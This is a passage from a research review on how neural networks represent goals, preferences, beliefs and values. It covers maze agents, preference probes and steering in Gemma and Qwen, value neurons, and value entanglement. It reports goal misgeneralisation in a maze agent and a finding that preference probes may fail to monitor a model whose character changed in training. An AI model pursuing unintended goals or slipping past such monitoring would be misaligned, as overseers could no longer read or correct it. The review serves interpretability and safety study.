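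When the cheese was away from the top-right corner, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still navigates competently but towards something its designers didn't intend. Three distances in the maze could be used to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network seemed more likely to go to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even when the number of steps was the same, although only the steps affect how soon the reward arrives.

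About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mainly carry the location of the cheese, but also something else that affects behaviour.

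The researchers could also write a false location into the network. Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze. They scored such edits by the average probability (a geometric mean) of each correct move on the way to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695. These scores are per move, so even at 0.695 the chance of making ten correct moves in a row is less than 3%. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The edits also worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner.

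In another edit, the researchers subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the network ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese. The edit seems mostly to have removed a belief about where the cheese was, rather than a desire for cheese. In most of the examples they show, the network behaved just as it did when there was no cheese in the maze. The vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a vector for wanting cheese should work wherever the cheese is. Adding a vector for wanting cheese should also make the network more likely to go for it, but adding this one had no effect.

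A similar vector for the top-right corner did make the network more likely to go there, and Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the corner's priority. But they made the vector by comparing the original maze with a version in which a path reached further into the corner, so adding it might have led the network to represent such a path. If subtracting the vector lowered the corner's priority, the network should have avoided the corner, but it didn't.

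### A language model's map of a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar information in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, with # for walls, A for its own position and G for the goal. The researchers prompted it to reach G in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from completely open to maze-like.

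The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and again after it had reasoned but before it answered. They trained probes to predict, from these activations and a square's coordinates, whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. On 11 × 11 grids, a small neural-network probe classified about 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The map can therefore be decoded from the activations, but not as a simple weighted sum of them.

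The probe correctly labelled the goal's square in 83–99% of cases, depending on grid size, and the agent's in 72–100%, but it blurred the map by also giving those labels to neighbouring squares. The single most likely square for the goal or the agent was on average less than two steps from the right one, even in the largest grids. The probe's overall accuracy dropped from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

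The model's planned moves showed a different pattern. A decoder that predicted the next ten moves at once got the first one right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best result for getting all of the first five moves right was 7.3%, from activations before reasoning, which is low but well above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. The model seems to represent a rough route at first, and then to carry more information about its next move and less about the rest of the grid.

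To find out whether the model acted on the map, Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with what the model did:

| Grid size | Moves that were optimal on the real grid | Moves that were optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that the decoded map would justify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
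| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Across all sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's mistakes come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

Some of this agreement may be due to chance. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead closer to any given square, so a randomly wrong map would justify about half of all mistakes. In grids with a few walls, the decoded map justified 82–88% of mistakes, well above half, but in the most maze-like grids it justified only 37%.

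The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, averaging about 87% against 82.5%. If the decoded map were exactly what the model believed, and the model acted on its beliefs, the decoded map should have been the better predictor. Moves that didn't fit the decoded map usually fit the real grid (61–87% of them, depending on grid size), so the model evidently had better information than the probe recovered. The match improved when the researchers counted a move as correct for any of several likely positions of the agent and goal, but allowing more positions makes a match easier to get.

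They also tested whether changing the activations changed the model's moves. They took two 7 × 7 grids that called for different moves and copied activations from one into the other, one layer at a time. In 456 attempts, the model's move never changed. Copying all layers at once did change it, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer, but this comes close to showing the model a different grid. So the probe can read the map from the activations, but the experiment didn't show that the model uses those activations. The evidence from the maze-solver is stronger because changing one activation there could redirect the network.

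### Knowing where the goal is and wanting to get there

Even a perfect map that the model demonstrably used would represent a belief, not a desire. A goalkeeper and a striker both know where the goal is, so a probe that decoded the goal's location from their brains would produce the same result for each and would not show which of them wanted the ball to go in.

In Arghal and colleagues' experiment, the prompt always named G as the goal, so the probe can't distinguish "this is the square I am trying to reach" from "this is the square marked G". GPT-OSS-20B would also need G's position to follow an instruction to avoid it, or to answer a question about the grid without moving. The information the probe finds can be true or false and should change when G moves, whereas the instruction to reach G stays the same wherever G is.

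In the maze-solver, any desire for cheese must lie largely in how the later layers use the cheese's location. They turn "cheese on the left" into "go left". A network trained to flee from cheese could have the same 11 channels and turn the same information into "go right". This is why writing a false location into a channel redirects the network without changing its goal. Changing the desire would mean changing how the later layers use the location, which the cheese vector didn't do.

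A revaluation test could separate belief from desire. Researchers could keep the grid the same and change the instruction from reaching G to avoiding it. Activity that still encoded G's position would count as belief. Activity that changed with the instruction might represent the desire, or it might only record which instruction the model had read.

Arghal and colleagues did find one sign that the model might have a goal the prompt hadn't given it. They put a key in some of the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door to unlock, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. This association might amount to a weak desire for keys, but it could also be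 a mistaken belief that the key would be needed, especially as the prompt explained how keys and doors work. The model's moves would be the same in either case, as Ann's and Ben's choices were.

### Predicting which new goals an agent will choose

Predicting what an agent will pursue from how it was trained may be easier than finding a desire inside its network. Brown and Young (2026) tried such predictions in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using small maze-solving networks with 4.8 million weights each. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring), which gives 12 possible goals. Twelve agents learned one goal, and 96 learned one goal and then another. The researchers later added 190 agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, for a total of 298.

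They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, including objects with a colour and shapes it had never seen. Each agent faced each of the 276 pairs in 100 mazes. Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent, so an agent could have preferred a red ring to a blue plus, the blue plus to a black cross, and the black cross to the red ring.

Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving each object a score $V$ for each agent, much like a chess rating, so that the chance of choosing $A$ over $B$ depends only on the difference:

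$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's choices and used them to predict the rest. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents' preferences were therefore largely coherent, even between objects that had never been goals.

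The researchers also predicted choices from an agent's training history alone. Their method adds up a value for an object's colour and a value for its shape, and simulates how training on each goal would change these values. If all values start at zero, training on a goal with features $g$ gives another object with features $o$ a value of

$$V(o) = V(g)\,\frac{o^{\top} M g}{g^{\top} M g}$$

where $M$ is a fitted table of how strongly training on one feature carries over to another. For an agent trained on a red cross, the published table gives a blue cross about 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond only 29%. Shape counts for more than colour here, as other researchers have found for networks of this type.

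Using the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, the method predicted the preferred object 87.7% of the time when reaching neither object was also a possible outcome, and 79.0% of the time when only the choice between the two objects counted. These figures include agents used in the fitting, but the prediction error was only about 1% higher for training histories left out of it. A version that used only the last goal did worse, at 77.3% and 71.7%.

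An agent's last goal isn't enough to explain its preferences, because earlier goals persist. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, training on the second strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left it with a weaker preference for the second goal's new feature. The order of training mattered in such cases, though a version of the method that ignored order did almost as well overall. Brown and Young studied one kind of network and one kind of task, with a single training run for each history.

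The fitted scores behave like utilities, but they summarise choices, so we can't tell from them whether anything inside the network corresponds to a score. An agent trained on red crosses might go to a red diamond because it values red things, or because it mistakes the diamond for a cross, which is easy to do when each object is drawn in 16 × 16 pixels. The diamond would get the same score whether the agent chose it because of its values or because of a false belief.

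## A direction in language models that tracks both preference and truth

Researchers have fitted scores like Brown and Young's to language models' choices and then looked for those scores in the models' activations.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and asked again with the order swapped. They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and chose the numbers that best reproduced the model's choices:

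$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the two mean utilities, $s$ is how much that gap typically varies, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, which converts any number into a probability. If one outcome's mean utility is 1 point higher than another's and both utilities have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84% of the time. Larger models fitted this scheme better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

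Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the activations it produced in the model. In the larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

The prompt presents each option as an observation and asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. The scores are not strictly utilities, because they depend on what the model thinks the observation implies. A model could give the parrot a low score because it doesn't care for parrots or because it expects the bird to be unhappy.

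### Finding a preference direction

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used tasks instead of outcomes. They gave two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, two tasks at a time and let each model pick one to carry out. The pool of 6,000 tasks included real users' requests, competition mathematics and requests for help with crimes. The researchers fitted a linear probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on 1,000 and tested it on the remaining 1,000. They took the activations from prompts containing a single task, so there was no choice between tasks for the probe to detect.

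On the test tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872.

A probe could do well here just by recognising types of task. If Gemma likes mathematics, for example, a probe that detects mathematics can predict many of its preferences. To test this, Gilg and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to a text encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. This probe did worse than those fitted to either model's own activations, especially on topics left out of training. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, used a smaller encoder and found a correlation of 0.35 on new topics, compared with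 0.82 for Gemma. A version of Gemma that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant reached 0.63, so a good part of the signal was present before the training that is supposed to give the model its preferences.

Changing what the model likes while keeping the task the same is more informative. When researchers told the model in a prompt that it adored or hated cheese, the changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. In a harder test, they gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence so that the character either loved or loathed some subject. The task on that subject had the largest change in score of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons with Gemma and 26 of 28 with Qwen.

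### Steering with it

In Gemma, the direction also affects choices. Gilg and colleagues took 150 pairs of tasks and, while Gemma processed the prompt, added the direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from the activations for the other's. The probability that Gemma chose a task rose from about 0.01 with the strongest push away from it to about 0.99 with the strongest push towards it. These figures are a single finding, because pushing Gemma away from one task meant pushing it towards the other. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the maximum strength after seeing the results, but an effect this large hardly depends on that choice.

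In a pilot with ten pairs, the same method barely worked on Qwen. It moved the probability by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma at a similar strength, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. A quantity that can be read from a network evidently can't always be changed there.

Gemma also doesn't need the direction to make its choices. When the researchers removed it from the activations, Gemma made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs. They think other directions carry enough of the same information. Removing a random direction changed more choices, up to a quarter of them, which is strange because one random direction among 5,376 dimensions should matter very little. The removal result is hard to interpret until someone explains this.

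### The same direction under other personas

Language models can portray personas other than their default assistant. Gilg and colleagues tested whether the direction they found in the assistant also works for personas with different tastes.

The researchers paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. They added a response that complied with each request and recorded the probe's score at the end of the response. With Gemma as the usual assistant, the harmful exchanges scored 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones. When the prompt told Gemma that it was a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, they scored 1.15 points higher. The text encoder's scores also changed, but the harmful exchanges still scored lower, by 1.01 instead of 3.23. Gemma seems to use the same direction to represent whatever its current character favours.

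The difference changed sign only in Gemma at the end of the response. It shrank towards zero without changing sign in Gemma at the end of the request and in Qwen at both points.

The assistant's probe also partly predicts the preferences of other characters. The evil character's utilities correlate at −0.146 with the assistant's, so a probe that only predicted the assistant's preferences should have correlated negatively with them. On activations from the evil character, the probe's predictions correlated at +0.243 with that character's utilities. This accounts for only about 6% of the variation in those utilities, and in the project's earlier report, the correlation was −0.16 for the same character with a slightly different probe. But for all six characters, the probe predicted the character's utilities better than the assistant's utilities did. Steering with the direction also changed every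 character's choices. It could make even the evil character pick harmless tasks, so the direction can't just represent obedience to the persona prompt.

When the researchers trained Qwen to be sadistic instead of prompting it to be, the probes barely transferred between the assistant and the sadist. The probe fitted to the assistant correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the probe fitted to the sadist correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's. A probe fitted to a well-behaved assistant may therefore be of little use for monitoring a model whose character has changed during training.

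### True statements score higher than false ones

Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe only to choices between tasks, but its scores also separate true statements from false ones. They used about 500 true and 500 false commonsense claims, keeping only facts that both Gemma and Qwen reliably got right. Each claim appeared either as something the user asked the model to say or as the model's answer to a question. True claims scored higher than false ones by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random true claim would outscore a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% of the time in Qwen.

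Anyone using such a probe to monitor a model's preferences could therefore mistake a difference in belief for a difference in preference. Grabenhorst and Báez-Mendoza's decoder had a similar problem in the monkey amygdala, where a pattern that signalled a likely reward also signalled a large one.

One explanation is that the models prefer to say true things. Developers train assistants to be accurate, so a request to state a falsehood goes against the assistant's preferences. If so, the probe measures preference alone, and the model's beliefs affect the score only by determining which statements it prefers to make.

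Alternatively, the models might represent truth and goodness separately, and the probe might combine them, like the unit that carries $p + u$. A different weighted sum of the same activations could then separate the two.

Both results could also reflect a general sense of good and bad, in which accuracy, decent behaviour and pleasant outcomes all count as good. If so, no reweighting of this signal would yield a pure measure of preference.

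Lu, Song and Wang (2025) provide the strongest evidence for such a general signal in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements on controversial topics such as abortion, and found the direction along which its activations varied most. Scores along this direction correlated at 0.964 with scores along a direction for pleasant and unpleasant words, and at 0.995 with scores along a direction for true and false claims about the order of letters in the alphabet.

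Steering along this direction changed the model's factual answers and the reasons it gave for them. For example, the model defended the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically by writing that "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues found similar effects in all eight models they tested.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because the model was about to give one of two answers each time. Its activations would then fall into two clusters, and scores along any two directions that separate the clusters will be highly correlated. Lu and colleagues suggest that the direction controls assent. Agreeing that abortion should be legal and agreeing that "a" comes before "b" both involve assent, regardless of what the model represents as good. Assent explains less of Gilg and colleagues' result, because they fitted their probe to choices between tasks rather than verdicts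 on statements.

Other findings point towards a general signal. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all 14 models it covers, moral rules and other norms share a direction that runs from unacceptable to acceptable. In Gilg and colleagues' experiments, steering changed what Gemma reported about a text as well as which task it picked. When they subtracted the preference direction from a harmless passage in a long document, in 49% of runs Gemma reported ethical problems that weren't there. When they steered a neutral passage elsewhere in the document instead, this fell to 2%. A change in Gemma's task preferences alone wouldn't obviously make it report misconduct in a harmless text.

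*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a direction for truth can arise. True statements tend to appear in text alongside other true statements, so a network that tracks truth gets better at predicting what comes next. If falsehoods also tend to appear alongside other things people disapprove of, learning to predict text might also lead the network to link truth with goodness, but this is speculation.

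### What instructions to lie show

Telling a model to lie changes which statements it has reason to make without changing which ones are true. Gilg and colleagues told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar disgusted by accuracy. True claims had scored 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones, but after this instruction they scored 1.84 lower.

Suppose the gap has a preference part $a$, which the instruction exactly reverses, and a truth part $b$, which it leaves alone. Then

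$$a + b = 1.9 \quad\text{and}\quad -a + b = -1.84,$$

which gives $a = 1.87$ and $b = 0.03$. On these assumptions, almost none of the gap comes from truth itself. The assumptions are generous, though. If the liar's taste for falsehood is stronger than the assistant's taste for truth, $b$ could be considerably larger.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that the probe measures a preference for saying true things, because a direct instruction to lie also reversed the scores from the text encoder, which isn't choosing anything. The wording of the prompt can evidently be enough to reverse the scores. The effect was also weaker in Qwen.

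Even directions fitted to truth can reverse. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, also studied Gemma-3-27B. They fitted one direction to correct and incorrect answers to factual questions and another to answers about ethics. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the scores along both directions reversed. They suggest that these directions may have tracked the answer the model treated as expected of it, which is normally the true or ethical one.

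So the reversal in Gilg and colleagues' experiment can't rule out that their probe mixes preference with a "truth" signal of this kind. It is evidence against the probe mixing preference with a truth signal that stays the same regardless of what the model is required to say.

Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction to data that included opposite-day prompts, and it separated correct from incorrect answers with or without the opposite-day instruction. But its scores still reversed on some questions during role-play. For example, after a conversation in which the model claimed to be conscious, the scores reversed for questions about its consciousness but stayed roughly the same for questions about basic science.

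### An experiment that could decide

To choose between the three explanations, researchers would have to vary truth, preference and pleasantness independently. They could measure preference by letting the model choose which of two statements to say, and shift it with prompts like the ones about cheese. Pleasantness can vary while truth stays the same, since it is true both that smallpox no longer kills anyone and that malaria still does. The explanations predict different effects on the probe's score:

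| What the direction carries | True instead of false, equally preferred and pleasant | More preferred, equally true and pleasant | More pleasant, equally true and preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference only | No change | Rises | No change |
| A mixture of preference and truth | Rises | Rises | No change |
| A general sense of good and bad | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Steering would provide a second test. Researchers could add the preference direction to the model's activations for a statement and then ask the model whether the statement is true. If the direction represents only preference, the model should become more likely to produce the statement but no more likely to answer that it is true.

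Researchers could also take a truth direction that still separates true from false on opposite day and subtract its contribution from the preference probe. If the adjusted probe still predicted and steered choices but no longer separated true from false, the original probe was a mixture of preference and truth, and people who want to monitor a model's preferences could use the adjusted version.

### "Value neurons" and the chance of being right

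Other researchers have looked for value in language models using the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, where "value" covers probability as well as utility. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons", using "neuron" to mean one number in a layer's list of activations.

To find the value neurons, they trained a small network to predict from a model's activations how much reward its answer would get. A correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect one 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly, its expected value is

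$$V = p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p.$$

With these rewards, expected value equals the probability of being right, so the experiment can't show that the neurons represent value rather than confidence.

Fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, even before it began answering. The predictions were only modestly accurate. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, they ranked the one it got right higher 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Predictions based on the length of the question alone did so 62% of the time, and for one model they were more accurate than the neurons on both sets.

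Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in an early layer of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to 37.0%, while its scores on two tests of factual recall changed little (42.6% to 46.2%, and 27.2% to 24.2%). Setting random neurons to zero had little effect on the mathematics score. The researchers take this as a tentative sign that the neurons are specific to reward. But solving a mathematics problem requires many abilities that recalling a fact doesn't, and the neurons might contribute to any of them. Xu and colleagues also caution that the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, and removing such neurons could disrupt the model regardless of what they represent.

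The dopamine neurons are named after brain cells that signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reviews recordings in which most midbrain dopamine neurons fire a short burst after an unexpected reward. They don't respond to a fully expected reward, and their activity drops if an expected reward fails to arrive. As an animal learns that a cue predicts the reward, the burst moves from the reward to the cue.

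In Xu and colleagues' version, a model solves a problem one paragraph at a time, and the prediction error is the change in expected value from one paragraph to the next:

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

They estimated each $V$ by letting the model finish the problem several times from that point and counting how often it succeeded. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a paragraph that raises the success rate from 30% to 80% has an error of +0.5, and one that lowers it from 80% to 20% has an error of −0.6. A small set of neurons predicted these errors. Using those neurons to pick the most promising of four candidates for each next paragraph gave an average accuracy of 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for picking at random. The signal is therefore useful, but it may only track changes in the chance of being right.

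Changing the prize would separate the two possibilities. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right:

| Chance of being right | Prize | Value signal | Belief signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 7% | 10 | 0.7 | 0.07 |

Raising the prize from 1 to 10 should raise a value signal tenfold and leave a belief signal unchanged. The last row adds another check, because a value signal should be the same for a 7% chance of 10 as for a 70% chance of 1. Dopamine neurons in monkeys show a similar pattern. According to Schultz, their response to a cue rises with both the probability and the size of the reward, and is the same for different combinations of the two that have equal expected value.

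Dopamine neurons also show how the test could go wrong. Their response to a reward adjusts to the range of rewards on offer, so the larger of two possible rewards produced the same burst in two conditions even though it was ten times as large in one as in the other. A value signal in a language model might adjust in the same way and be mistaken for a belief signal. Mixing large and small prizes within the same prompt would make this less likely. A larger prize might also change how carefully the model works, and so its chance of being right, but researchers could avoid that by giving it finished answers to assess. The test also works only if the prize changes how much the model values an answer, and telling it that the answer is worth 10 points may not do that.

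### Confidence and desirability

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) also define value as the likelihood of reaching a goal. They constructed conversations in which an assistant had to guess a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and got +1 or −1 for each attempt. They ran these conversations through Qwen3-8B and derived a direction from the difference between its activations just before and just after the assistant satisfied a rule it had already worked out.

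This direction behaves like confidence. Steering Qwen towards the high end made it reconsider less often while solving mathematics problems. It also made Qwen say yes more often when asked whether its answer would be correct, and less often when asked whether its answer would be incorrect.

The direction doesn't seem to represent how desirable something is. When Jiang and colleagues raised the score of one option in a prompt, the model was no more likely to pick that option. In contrast, Gilg and colleagues' preference direction could almost completely determine Gemma's choices. But the two results come from different models, and the preference direction also had little effect on the larger Qwen model.

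Even so, changing a model's preferences can affect its confidence. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen to pick a particular word from lists of options. Training raised the share of trials in which that word scored highest on the confidence direction from 21% to 36.2%. They then asked 20 of the trained models to solve programming problems and to use their preferred word when naming things in the code. The models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as the original model did when steered towards high confidence. Using other words had no such effect. Training the models to pick a word apparently also made them more confident about unrelated code containing that word.

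## Editing one kind of value in a language model without disturbing the rest

Side effects like the one Jiang and colleagues found matter to anyone who wants to correct one of a model's values. A developer who increases the weight a model gives to honesty doesn't want to reduce the weight it gives to kindness. Changing one value without affecting the rest requires the model's values to be separate from each other as well as from its beliefs.

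### Good deeds, good grammar and expensive watches

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models confuse moral goodness with good grammar and with high prices. People rarely confuse these, and can recognize that a confession to a crime is grammatical or that a watch costs the same whether or not its wearer is a good person.

The researchers started with 17 sentences about actions that ranged from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd. They wrote four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. For a second set, they added an irrelevant object to each original sentence, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, and varied its price across four levels. Each set therefore had 68 sentences in which morality varied independently of grammar or price. One group of people rated the first set for morality and another rated it for grammar, and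 their ratings hardly correlated (0.05). For the second set, the researchers looked up the objects' retail prices.

They then had 34 models rate the sentences. Every model's moral ratings closely matched people's (correlations of 0.91 to 0.99) and had almost nothing to do with grammar or price. But morality affected many models' ratings of the other two qualities:

| Model | Grammar ratings: correlation with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: correlation with morality | Price ratings: correlation with real prices (log scale) | Price ratings: correlation with morality |
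| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Qwen2.5 7B rated sentences for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to an ungrammatical one about paying for clean water.

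The confusion was most common in open-weight models, and the largest closed ones showed almost none. But the number of parameters didn't predict it, and models from the same family tended to behave alike, so how developers train a model may matter more than its size. Models might also give low ratings to both crimes and bad grammar because both are unusual in text. Cho and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5 7B with sentences that were about equally predictable to the model at every level of grammar. Its moral and grammar ratings still correlated at 0.40.

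Cho and colleagues describe all three qualities as kinds of value, but judgements of grammar and price are closer to beliefs, because they can be right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants. Even the moral ratings aren't strictly utilities, since a model can represent the fact that people condemn theft without having a preference about theft itself. The experiment found that a model's moral judgements can distort its answers to factual questions.

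To look for the cause inside the models, the researchers computed a direction for morality by subtracting the average activations for 48 sentences about terrible actions from the average for 48 about admirable ones. They found directions for grammar and price in the same way and scored every test sentence along all three. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the morality and grammar scores was 0.75 in the layer where it was highest. The price scores are harder to interpret because they correlated positively with morality in an early layer (0.37) and strongly negatively in a middle one (−0.80), even though the model rated objects as more valuable when they appeared alongside good deeds.

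Outsiders can't record the activations of closed models, so Cho and colleagues tested text encoders from OpenAI and Google. In OpenAI's, a sentence's score for grammar correlated at 0.68 with human ratings of its morality and at only 0.14 with human ratings of its grammar. Price and morality stayed separate in OpenAI's but not in Google's. These results are weak evidence about the companies' chat models, most of which hardly mixed up the different kinds of value. An encoder that mainly captures what a text means may keep little information about its grammar.

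### A repair that damaged moral judgement

Cho and colleagues then tried to stop the interference by changing the activations $x$ in one layer at a time:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,(d \cdot x)\,d$$

Here $d$ is the morality direction, scaled to length 1, and $d \cdot x$ is a sentence's score along it. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 is ordinary ablation, which removes the direction. This didn't work reliably, so the researchers set $\alpha$ to 2, which flips the sign of the score, so a score of 3 becomes −3.

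At the best layer, the reversal raised the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Editing the middle layers also improved its grammar ratings, and the researchers found similar effects in two other models. The edit can't have added any price information, so Qwen must have already contained more of it than its original ratings reflected.

But the same edit lowered the correlation between Qwen's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. If the direction had carried all of the model's moral information, reversing it should have brought the correlation to about −0.92, so the model evidently has other sources. The reversed signal could have roughly cancelled out the moral information that was left, which may be why the reversal improved the grammar ratings instead of making descriptions of crimes seem well written.

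After the edit, Cho and colleagues tested the model's factual knowledge only on the size of various animals, the warmth of US states and the wetness of different kinds of weather. The model's answers didn't change in any consistent way. But these questions are easy and have nothing to do with morality, so the tests could miss damage to factual knowledge in areas such as law or history.

The confusion seems to start before a model is trained as an assistant, because the directions were also correlated in versions of the three models without that training. Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes from the many ways people use words like "good". Their statement that the entanglement was equal with and without the later training fits only Qwen. In Mistral Small, the correlations in the two versions differed by more than 1 at the layers they compared, so one must have been positive and the other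 negative. Later training can evidently change how these directions relate.

### Truth and political lean

An earlier experiment raised the possibility that language models also link truth with political values. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give better ones. Three existing reward models trained on human preferences scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. This could have reflected the politics of the people whose preferences they learned, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones.

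The four training datasets covered science, facts from Wikipedia, questions that tempt models into false answers, and simple everyday facts. Each dataset was used to train models of three sizes, and all 12 combinations were tested on 13,855 pairs of political statements, one from the left and one from the right on the same topic. In 11 of the 12, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. The truth-trained models didn't favour the left on every topic. They favoured it on labour unions and renewable energy, but favoured the right on taxation and the death penalty.

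The datasets might have caused the political lean. They could contain political claims, or their false statements could share a stylistic feature with right-leaning ones, such as more negations. Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and they removed it before training. To test the effect of style, they trained a simple model that uses only short runs of words. It had a similar lean after training on the everyday facts but showed no clear relationship to the other results.

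A rival explanation is that the language models already linked truth with left-leaning views, so training them to reward truth also made them reward left-leaning views. Fulay and colleagues left the question open. The test statements could also have contributed to the result, because GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have made the left-leaning ones more accurate.

Later work makes it more likely that some of the lean comes from the underlying language models, but it doesn't show that the lean is related to truth. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews studies that found most leading models lean left on highly polarised topics. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and also found the strongest lean in larger models. One likely source is the training text. *What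 Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found an average of about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the datasets it analysed.

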